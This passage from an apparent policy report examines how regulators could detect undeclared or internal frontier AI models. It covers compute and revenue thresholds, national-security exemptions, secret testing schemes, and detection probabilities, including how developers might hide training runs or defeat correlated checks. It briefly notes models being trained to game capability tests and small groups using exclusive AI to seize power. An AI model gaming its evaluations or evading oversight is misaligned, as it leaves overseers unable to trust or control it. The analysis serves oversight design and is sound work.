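Kwon and Casper read the Act's research exemptions narrowly. One covers AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as a model that safety researchers train to misbehave so they can study it. Kwon and Casper think using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. California's definition of a frontier model has no research exception, so a purely experimental model counts once its training passes 10^26 FLOP.

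Dates can exempt a model too. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that developers with general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

### The revenue floor

Most of the state duties apply only to a "large" developer, one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer of frontier models still has to publish a basic report at release and disclose critical safety incidents, but doesn't have to send summaries about internal use.

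Revenue is a poor guide to whether a company has dangerous models in-house. A company can raise billions from investors without having any revenue. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that has never released a model, and says the US government has no visibility into it. Using the previous year's revenue also causes a delay, because a developer whose sales pass $500 million in March doesn't count as large until the following January.

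Legislators narrowed the revenue test during negotiations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that amendments raised the floor from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. In New York, the revenue test replaced one based on computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A computing test is better suited to a company with many chips and no customers.

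### How companies respond to thresholds

The best evidence that a reporting threshold changes behaviour comes from mergers. US companies must notify the government before completing a merger above a certain size. In December 2000 Congress raised the main threshold from $15 million to $50 million, effective February 2001. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann compared the deals that no longer needed a notice with larger deals that still did, before and after the change. He needed this comparison because the economy slowed in 2001 and mergers of all sizes became less common. The larger deals showed what would probably have happened to the smaller ones if the threshold had stayed the same.

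Notifications fell by about 70%. Investigations of the newly exempt deals dropped almost to zero, while mergers between competitors, the kind most likely to harm customers, rose sharply among exempt deals relative to larger ones. The same kinds of mergers were illegal in 2002 as in 2000, and the government could still challenge a small merger in court. The main change was that officials no longer heard about these deals in advance.

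Wollmann's result shows that companies made more of the deals officials might have opposed once they no longer had to announce them, but it does not show companies splitting large deals to fit under $50 million. Bank deposits are a closer comparison for splitting. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers used to break a large sum into several smaller deposits. Splitting a transaction to avoid the report is now a federal crime with a sentence of up to five years in prison, even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the customer knew splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement the same year. Banks must also add up cash transactions made in one day if they know the transactions are for the same person.

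No court, regulator or published study appears to have shown an AI developer splitting or shrinking a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the laws are new, the Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and outsiders rarely see how a company planned a run. There are also too few models for a study like Wollmann's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With that many models, researchers could look for a suspicious cluster just below the threshold, provided developers disclosed their figures.

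The incentives also differ. A customer loses almost nothing by splitting a deposit, but a developer that trains with less computing power usually gets a weaker model, which a leading company is unlikely to accept just to avoid paperwork. It gives up much less by deciding that a modification isn't substantial or that internal use isn't extensive, so these judgements seem a likelier source of undeclared models than training runs kept below the threshold.

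The merger study may matter most if governments raise their thresholds. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, while work on criteria for systemic risk moved down the list. A higher threshold would exempt many ordinary models, but it would also remove some models from officials' view, and Wollmann's findings suggest that companies might then use those models differently.

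### Possible remedies

One remedy is to count more of the compute from related training runs towards a model's total. The state laws already combine the stages of training a single model, and could also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data or to train the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled. But a large base model may have hundreds of descendants, and if each inherits the full total, a minor adjustment for a single customer would count as a new frontier model and require its own paperwork. The Commission gives a similar reason for its one-third rule, which is meant to exclude ordinary modifications. Legislators could instead copy the banking law and penalise splitting a project only when the purpose is to avoid a report, but prosecutors would then have to prove why engineers organised the project as they did.

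Rules could also place duties on developers instead of on individual models. A qualifying developer would have to list every model above some low threshold, whatever it called the model and whether or not it planned to release it. Whether a model counts as deployed or as research would then matter much less. The list would include many harmless models, and someone would still have to decide which versions need a separate entry. The test for qualifying would need to include spending or computing capacity, because a revenue test alone would miss companies with nothing to sell.

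A third option is to let officials designate a model that falls below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria that include the model's size, test results and number of users. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. California's bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but amendments replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which the legislature can ignore. Companies object that they can't plan around rules an official may change. A more basic problem is that officials can't designate an undeclared model they have never heard of. User numbers are also little help in assessing a model that has no outside users.

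The most direct approach is to base the duty on what a model can do. Governor Gavin Newsom argued for this when he vetoed SB 53's predecessor in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. The America First Policy Institute proposes that a company disclose any system that matches or exceeds its own best performance, at any stage of development. Performance would be measured by classified hacking tests that the government is developing under an executive order of June 2026. The order's scheme is voluntary and centres on models that companies plan to release. The institute suggests either extending it to internal models and requiring companies to give agencies access to them, or having companies report regularly on what their best internal models can do.

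This trigger doesn't depend on counting operations, keeps pace with progress, and applies before release. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies, and the company would normally be the one testing an internal model. Kwon and Casper warn that companies may train models to get the result they want on such tests. Hacking scores would also miss a model that is unusually good at biology, although the institute wants similar tests for other dangers once they become serious enough.

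A disclosure standard set by the company's own best model also leaves out models that score just below it. If the best model scores 80 and a safeguard-free version of an older model scores 78, the company has to disclose only the best model, even though the older version may be easier to misuse. The standard would work better alongside a company-wide list of models. Officials would learn from the list that the older version exists, and could use the test scores to help decide which models to examine first.

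## National-security exemptions and classified work

A model that exceeds every computing threshold can still stay off a regulator's list if it is part of secret government work. Security law usually moves oversight of such a model from regulators and the public to a few officials with security clearances, who may work for the agency that wants to use the model.

### How security law removes a project from view

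Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private contractor does the work. The Act therefore gives the European Commission and its AI Office no visibility into these systems. Any remaining oversight is national, for example by a defence ministry's auditors or a parliamentary committee.

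The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Under Recital 24, a military system falls under the Act if it is used for civilian purposes or ordinary policing, even temporarily. The exemption also mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A company that builds a classified product on its commercial model would therefore still seem obliged to notify the Commission of the commercial model. A model trained from scratch for one defence ministry is a harder case, because the company could argue that it never placed the model on the market.

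California's SB 53 has no general exemption for security work, but it lets developers redact their published safety frameworks and release reports to protect national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. The state's Office of Emergency Services doesn't automatically receive the full text, though the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit. The redaction clause applies only to published documents, so a developer can't easily use it to omit a secret model from the confidential risk summaries it sends to the office.

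Federal classification is a stronger barrier because unauthorised disclosure can be a crime. A state official without a clearance can't lawfully receive classified details, even if state law requires the developer to send them. Members of the developer's own board may also be barred from receiving them. The sponsoring agency can still see the work, as can its inspector general (an internal watchdog) and the relevant committees of Congress, to the extent that the agency informs them.

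Under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, officials can classify a company's discovery only if the government owns or controls the information or someone produced it for the government. The order also forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Other laws can restrict private research. In 1978 the government used the Invention Secrecy Act, which allows secrecy orders on patent applications, to stop the computer scientist George Davida from discussing an encryption device he had invented, but it withdrew the order within months, after protests.

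A company can also build models only for government customers. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models available only to people working in classified US government environments. The announcement made their existence public. The agencies that buy such models can test them, but outside evaluators can't. Under California's definition of deployment, supplying a frontier model to a federal agency would probably require a public release report, but the company could redact much of it.

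Even the developer may not know how a model is changed after delivery. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, agencies may customise commercial AI internally or develop their own. Their contracts must ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency could therefore train a purchased model further, creating a version that appears on no company's list.

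NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for using AI lawfully. It calls for a new policy that includes reporting requirements, and for a classified annex within 90 days. It gives no new role to Congress or inspectors general, though their existing powers still apply. It replaced a 2024 memorandum whose accompanying guidance directed agencies to inventory their high-impact AI uses each year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a US privacy group, calls the new memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

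### The voluntary testing scheme

The main federal scheme for commercial models that aren't yet public is voluntary. It comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no mandatory licensing and requires no reports to Congress.

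The scheme may miss internal-only models because the 30 days lead up to a planned release. The America First Policy Institute thinks the clause about models under development might cover them, but finds it unclear whether the clause provides for any government access or testing, or at what stage. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to identify the risks.

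The White House announced on 3 August that the detailed framework was finished. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

Officials discussed the framework with more than ten companies at a closed meeting the next day. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only the companies attending received the details. Gao also reports that the framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same. The public therefore knows the framework's outline, but not what score brings a model under it or whether a model for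 internal use can qualify.

Some members of Congress also knew little about the framework. Gao reports that five Democratic senators had asked the White House for its criteria before the meeting. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The White House still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

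The government's control seems tighter in practice than the word "voluntary" suggests. Gao reports that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved each partner. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name the models or the legal power it used. If this is right, the NSA knows about more models than the order alone would reveal to it, but outsiders can't tell whether that includes models built only for internal use.

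Once the government knows about a model, it can restrict access to it, as the June export controls show. According to the America First Policy Institute, the Commerce Department acted after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its 12 June order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing the models. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. The department allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

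Even if the order had also covered successors to the two models it reportedly named, officials would still have needed to learn when a successor existed. The institute proposes regular company reports, which could be monthly and include test scores and the computing power used to run internal models.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described negotiations in September over a stronger measure, a bill that would let the government stop a dangerous release, with a right of appeal to the courts. That power would do little about models that companies keep internal. A proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would address internal models more directly by making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.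 A task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is also shaping the government's relationship with developers.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In December the public learned that unreleased models had helped find weaknesses in encryption, but federal officials had known for some time. In private discussions that VandeHei dates to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal AI testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics.

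The NSA then asked the companies to pause this research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who say all three did. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had largely stopped in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December, the day the government issued a public warning. In one, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Readers could not judge between these descriptions because neither the government nor the companies named an affected algorithm.

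Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the new federal standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected. The statement doesn't mention a pause.

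The companies told federal officials about these findings, so the episode isn't evidence that a model was hidden from every overseer. But the NSA had information that independent cryptographers and businesses relying on the encryption did not. The published accounts don't establish whether anyone had told congressional committees or state regulators. Without the dates, a California official can't tell which quarterly risk summary might have covered the models involved.

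The NSA is considering stricter rules. Geo News reports that these could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. If they were binding, an outside evaluator without a clearance might no longer be able to test how well a model breaks codes. One of the sources said some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own work.

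A company and the NSA have kept a cryptographic discovery secret before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing what became the US government's Data Encryption Standard found a powerful method of attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the design against it but, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it independently around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith gave the company's account in 1994. The secrecy protected an advantage for well over a decade, but it also left other designers unaware of an attack that might work on their ciphers.

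### Who knew about earlier secret programmes

Special access programmes are US classified projects with tighter limits on access than ordinary classified work. The existence of some is itself secret. The Pentagon must normally report on its programmes to four congressional committees each year, but the Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement for the most sensitive ones. The details then go only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, a total of eight of the 535 members of Congress.

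Timber Wind, a special access programme to develop a nuclear-powered rocket for missile defence, became public through a leak in April 1991, when Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists disclosed it. He asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, and the inspector general concluded in December 1992 that officials had not adequately justified the special restrictions. This internal review came only after an outsider had learned of the project and complained.

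The NSA's telephone-records programme was much larger, and its history shows that some overseers can know much more than others. From October 2001 the agency collected records of which numbers Americans called, when, and for how long, but not what they said. The programme ran on the president's authority alone until 2006, when it moved to secret court orders.

| When | Who learned of the programme |
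|---|---|
| October 2001 | White House and NSA officials, a few Justice Department lawyers, the telephone companies involved, and the leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees |
| January 2002 | The presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret |
| August 2002 | The NSA's inspector general |
| From May 2006 | Other judges on that court, as they renewed the orders |
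| 2010 and 2011 | Members of Congress who read a classified briefing paper; in 2011 the House committee did not pass on the letter offering it |
| June 2013 | The public |

In 2006 *USA Today* reported on a huge NSA database of calls, but the government didn't confirm it and some companies disputed the details. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, publicly asked Director of National Intelligence James Clapper whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, adding "not wittingly". Wyden knew about the programme, but it was classified, so he didn't publicly contradict Clapper. That June *The Guardian* published a court order to Verizon that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

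Even the overseers who knew about the programme depended on the NSA's account of it. In early 2009 the surveillance court learned that the agency had been checking new records against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the court's standard of suspicion. By then the judges had been renewing the programme for more than two years based on an inaccurate description.

Once the programme was public, people outside it could challenge its legal basis and its results. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what the law allowed. Congress ended the bulk collection that year.

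### Secrecy and the misuse of power

The case for secrecy is strongest for technical details that would immediately help an attacker. If a model finds a flaw in widely used encryption, publishing the method would put banks and hospitals at risk until they could replace it. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that the government is right to decide who sees such research and when, according to Geo News.

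Secrecy protects people less if others can soon make the same discovery. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry out whatever research Americans could not. Anthropic and OpenAI's statement cites a similar view from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. These objections are stronger against a long research pause than against withholding a method for a few months while people install better encryption.

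The danger of misuse arises when a classified project unites government officials and company leaders, who normally check each other. Regulators can expose a company's wrongdoing, and a company can refuse or publicly challenge an improper government request. If senior officials and company leaders both benefit from a secret model, neither has much reason to expose the other, and classification can stop everyone else from learning enough to object. In their work on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues treat exclusive access to powerful AI as one of the main ways a small group could seize power. Such a group might use a classified model to plan cyberattacks or monitor opponents while describing the project as national defence.

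There is no public evidence that anyone has used a classified frontier model in this way. The NSA's telephone-records programme is a more modest warning. Telephone companies gave the agency records for years without a court order, and Congress later gave companies that had helped with the surveillance immunity from lawsuits. Many of the officials involved apparently thought they were acting lawfully, and because the programme was secret, most people who disagreed could not test that belief in court. One company, Qwest, reportedly refused to take part because of legal doubts, but this did not become public until 2006.

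AI could also remove a practical safeguard. A surveillance programme or weapons project needs many staff, any of whom might refuse or report an order. If a model can do much of their work, fewer people need to know about the project.

### Oversight without publication

Inspectors general with the right clearances could examine a secret model without publishing anything about it. They could ask the agency to list every AI system it has bought, modified or built, then check the list against contracts and computing records. But their authority covers agencies, so they may have trouble investigating a company's private projects. They may also learn of a project late. The NSA's inspector general did not get access to the telephone-records programme until about ten months after it began. The Secretary of Defense can stop a Pentagon inspector general's investigation on security grounds, although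 Congress must then receive an explanation. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, which may make their successors more cautious.

Congressional committees are more independent of the president, but a briefing is of limited use if the members can't discuss it with experts. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not fully evaluate the wider surveillance programme without being able to consult staff or lawyers. To evaluate a secret AI model, committees would need technical staff with security clearances who could question the developer and, if possible, test the model themselves.

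A third approach is to declare that a project exists but keep its content secret. A developer's list could include an entry such as "model 14, classified", along with the sponsoring agency and the cleared body that checks the project. A state regulator would then know what was missing from the list and whom to ask about it. Anthropic's public announcement of Claude Gov suggests that companies can sometimes disclose this much safely. For a few projects, even the sponsor's name could reveal too much, and the full entry would have to go to a cleared overseer instead.

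The entry would also need to indicate the project's size. The Justice Department publicly reported 212 applications to the surveillance court for business records in 2012, the category that included the telephone-records orders. Readers could not tell from that figure that a single order could cover millions of people. A bare count of classified models could be just as uninformative, since one might be a small translation tool and another the most capable system the company has trained. Giving a broad range for the computing power used to train and run each model would help distinguish them, but foreign governments would also learn roughly how much the United States was investing.

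## How the chance of detection is calculated

Even an overseer with the legal right and the clearances to read a developer's records has time to check only some of them. Probability theory gives the chance that a partial check reveals an undisclosed model or project. Game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on other people's decisions, helps predict how a developer with something to hide would respond to the checks.

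### Checking a random sample

Suppose a developer gives an auditor a log of 100,000 computing jobs, each labelled with the model it was for. A fraction f of the labels are false, because those jobs were for a model the developer hasn't declared. An auditor who checks one job at random has a 1 − f chance of picking one with a true label. If the auditor checks n jobs, the chance that all their labels are true is about (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one false label is about 1 − (1 − f)^n.

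If 1% of the labels are false and the auditor checks 300 jobs, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the length of the log, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million jobs as on 100,000. It falls sharply when false labels are rarer. If only one label in 1,000 is false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

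The formula also assumes that auditors recognise a false label when they see it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops that assumption in an example about audits of companies that handle personal data. The auditor inspects eight of a company's 20 internal controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any particular fault is therefore 8/20 × 0.8, or 32%. Over three yearly audits it rises to 1 − 0.68^3, or about 69%, provided the auditor draws a new sample each year and the fault is still there. If Illinois's yearly audits had the same detection rate, a developer would have about a 31% chance of keeping something hidden for three years.

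The formula works only if the hidden item is on the list. If a developer deletes the secret jobs from the log, no false labels remain, and the auditor could check all 100,000 entries and find nothing. Sampling a declaration tests whether its entries are correct, but to test whether it is complete, the overseer has to sample from a list that the developer didn't write.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses electricity consumption to list US sites where chips could be hidden. In one scenario, someone splits a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP among about 130 sites with 16 H100 chips each, and hides each group of chips at a business that uses at least five times as much power as the chips do. About 235,000 sites use enough power to qualify. Inspectors visiting these sites at random would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year for two years to have a 95%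 chance of finding at least one group. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

A smaller project is harder to find. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 13 such sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right place. If they missed the chips half the time, they would need roughly twice as many visits. Parshall also excludes off-grid sites that generate their own power, so a developer using one would be missing from this list too.

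### When concealment pays

Let p be the chance that the overseer detects the concealment, F the penalty, and G what the developer gains by concealing. Concealment doesn't pay when p × F is greater than G. If the gain is $10 million and the penalty $50 million, the overseer needs a chance of detection above 20%.

That condition applies when the developer keeps its gain even if the overseer catches it. If the overseer can take the gain away, the developer gains only when it escapes detection, and it can expect to lose by concealing when p is greater than G / (G + F). In the same example, the necessary chance of detection falls to about 17%. Parshall uses this version. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives it for arms-control treaties.

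*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates a higher chance of detection as a better deterrent than a higher fine. This makes sense if a company that is caught also loses customers or government contracts. Doubling the chance of detection doubles all of these expected losses, while doubling the fine raises only the expected fine.

The fines in the American state laws look small compared with what a leading model could earn. Suppose hiding a model is worth $100 million to a developer, and the maximum penalty is the $1 million that California allows for a violation. Even certain detection wouldn't deter the developer if it kept the gain. If the state could take the gain away, the chance of detection would still have to exceed 99%, because a developer that was caught would lose only the fine. The EU's maximum is much larger for a big company. At 3% of turnover, a company with a turnover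 of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion, so a chance of detection above about 8% would be enough to deter it from hiding a model worth €100 million.

No fine is large enough to deter a developer that expects to control a decisive technology, meaning one that would give it an economic or military lead nobody could overcome. The technology might be worth more than everything the company owns, so a court couldn't collect a fine that matched its value. A developer that succeeded might also become too powerful for the regulator to punish. As the gain G grows and the fine F stays fixed, the chance of detection needed to deter the developer, G / (G + F), approaches 100%.

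In that situation the overseer has to find the project early enough to stop it. Threatening executives with personal penalties such as prison might help, since shareholders bear most of the cost of a fine while a few insiders could enjoy the power. Parshall argues that inspectors should aim for a higher chance of detection when a violator has more to gain, and estimates that going from 95% to 99% takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections. This estimate applies only when the hidden item is on the list and inspectors would recognise it.

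Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimate of p, so even an effective detection method won't deter developers who don't know about it, though it may still catch them.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may want to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to arms-control studies in the 1960s. In factory quality control, faults happen by accident, but a rule-breaker chooses when and where to break the rules and will avoid the places and dates that the inspector is known to favour.

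Avenhaus illustrates the problem using ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and the checks would waste money. If the inspectors then stopped, passengers would have no reason to pay. Neither situation is stable. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. In this example, inspectors check passengers at random, with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine.

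With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors should check 5% of passengers, because a fare dodger then pays as much on average as an honest passenger. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly matched this rule, yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors, so the checks weren't truly random.

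An inspector can do better than the equilibrium by publicly and credibly committing to an inspection rate. If the transport company promises to check slightly more than 5% of passengers, anyone who cares only about money will buy a ticket. An AI overseer could similarly publish how often it checks while keeping the dates secret.

A fixed quota of visits can let a developer work out when no visit will come. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises a classic game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. If an AI overseer may visit only twice a year and has done so by May, the developer knows it won't be visited again until January. The overseer could instead draw lots every week, with a 1-in-26 chance of a visit. That averages two visits a year, and the developer can't use past visits to predict the next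 one. Coverage would still be thin, since a model used for only four weeks would have about a 15% chance of being in use during a visit.

A fixed inspection date is sometimes better than a random one. Avenhaus considers a year that ends with an inspection certain to find any violation, with one additional inspection earlier in the year. If the developer can see the earlier inspection happen, it can start cheating as soon as the inspectors leave. If inspections are error-free, the best date under Avenhaus's formulas is exactly halfway through the year, so that a violation goes undetected for six months whether it begins at the start of the year or just after the earlier inspection.

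If the developer can't tell when the check takes place, perhaps because the overseer examines stored logs remotely, the overseer does best to choose the date at random. The developer can then expect to cheat for about 4.4 months before detection. Hiding the timing shortens this period by a month and a half without adding inspections.

### Combining several checks

Suppose an overseer uses three checks: an audit of job logs, a comparison with power records, and interviews with staff. Each would catch 40% of concealed models. If the checks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss a model is 0.6^3, or about 22%, so together they catch about 78%.

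If all three fail in the same cases, the overseer still catches only 40%. This could happen if the auditor, the power analyst and the interviewer all worked from the company's list of data centres, because they would all miss a model trained at an unlisted site.

The checks' failures will often be partly correlated. Suppose that in half of all cases the developer conceals the model so well that none of the three checks can work, while in the other half each check independently works 80% of the time. Each check then catches 40% of models overall. Together they catch about 50%, far below the 78% that an overseer would calculate by assuming independence across all cases.

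Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of treaty verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They say it is unclear how effective the last three are. There is good reason to expect some independence, because the layers use different kinds of evidence. But a developer that knows about all six will look for a method that defeats several at once, such as giving a secret project to a handful of loyal staff at a site with no monitoring.

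### What an alarm means

A check can also raise a false alarm, pointing to concealment where there is none. Suppose that before running any checks, an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer is hiding a model. The combined checks detect 78% of hidden models and raise a false alarm in 10% of cases where nothing is hidden. On average, 1,000 such cases would turn out as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
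|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is hiding a model | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Developer is hiding nothing | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 134 | 866 | 1,000 |

Of the 134 alarms, 39 are genuine, so an alarm raises the probability of concealment from 5% to about 29%. Most alarms are false because honest cases far outnumber cases of concealment. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 11 in 866, or about 1.3%.

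These results depend heavily on the starting estimate. An overseer who started at 1% would be at about 7% after the same alarm, while one who started at 20% would be at 66%. Two reasonable officials could disagree about what to do next even if they agreed on what the checks found.

Adding checks also adds false alarms. If each of three independent checks had a 10% false-alarm rate, at least one would go off in 27% of honest cases, and the chance of concealment after an alarm would be only 13%. To keep the combined rate at 10%, each check would need a rate of about 3.5%. An overseer could require two alarms before acting, but would miss more hidden models.

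Eliminating false alarms isn't realistic either. In Avenhaus's model, an inspector can avoid all false alarms only by ignoring all ambiguous evidence, and so never detects anything. False alarms also burden honest developers, which makes honesty slightly less attractive and raises the chance of detection needed for deterrence.

At 29%, an innocent explanation, such as an error in the computing totals, is still more likely than concealment. The overseer therefore has reason to investigate further before making any accusation. A sensible start is to secure the relevant records so that nobody can alter them, and ask the company to explain. Baker and colleagues suggest a permanent body where the two sides can resolve such questions, like those set up under some arms-control agreements.

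If the explanation is inadequate, they recommend a focused investigation, with more intensive checks of the site, project or staff under suspicion. Suppose the overseer runs a second check with the same error rates but different evidence. Another alarm would raise the probability from 29% to about 76%, and no alarm would lower it to about 9%. Repeating the original test on the same records would be much less useful, since whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

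Baker and colleagues then describe more intrusive steps, such as letting inspectors read the developer's code. In extreme cases, the overseer could demand that the company switch off some of its computers during the investigation. That could be justified at a probability of 29% if the suspected model might cause a catastrophe within days, but it would usually be a very costly response to what is probably a mistake. They also consider partial penalties to deter a developer from committing many small violations that each look ambiguous.

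In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that cheating is less risky when every anomaly can be blamed on a malfunction, and that an overseer who treats every bug as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms before using it, and having both sides agree in advance on steps for determining whether an anomaly was caused by technical error or malice. A domestic regulator could write similar steps into its rules, so that a company couldn't dismiss a routine follow-up as an accusation.

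### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers. The 5%, 40% and 10% in the examples are illustrative, as are the results calculated from them. An overseer can use the formulas to compare ways of spending its time, but not to tell a legislature how likely it is to find a hidden model. Field studies have measured the effects of unannounced inspections in other industries, where the inspectors were looking for different things.

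Researchers who have studied secret AI projects closely are also unsure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds it hard to estimate from public information how effective all the methods of finding hidden computers could be in combination. *Plan A*, AI Futures Project's proposal for slowing AI through an international agreement, comes with a model of covert projects, but the group still reports "substantial uncertainty" about the subject.

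The best way to measure the chance of detection would be to have cooperative developers hide test models and see whether overseers found them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and this kind of adversarial testing for their own methods. A precise estimate would require many trials. If overseers found four of ten hidden models, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 74%.

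## Accounting for a developer's computing power

Compute accounting can help detect jobs that a developer has deleted from its job log. A random check of the log would miss these jobs, but they still occupied chips. An overseer who knows how many chips the developer has can estimate how much computing those chips did, subtract the work the developer declared, and ask about the rest. The method covers only chips the overseer knows about, so it can't reveal an undeclared data centre.

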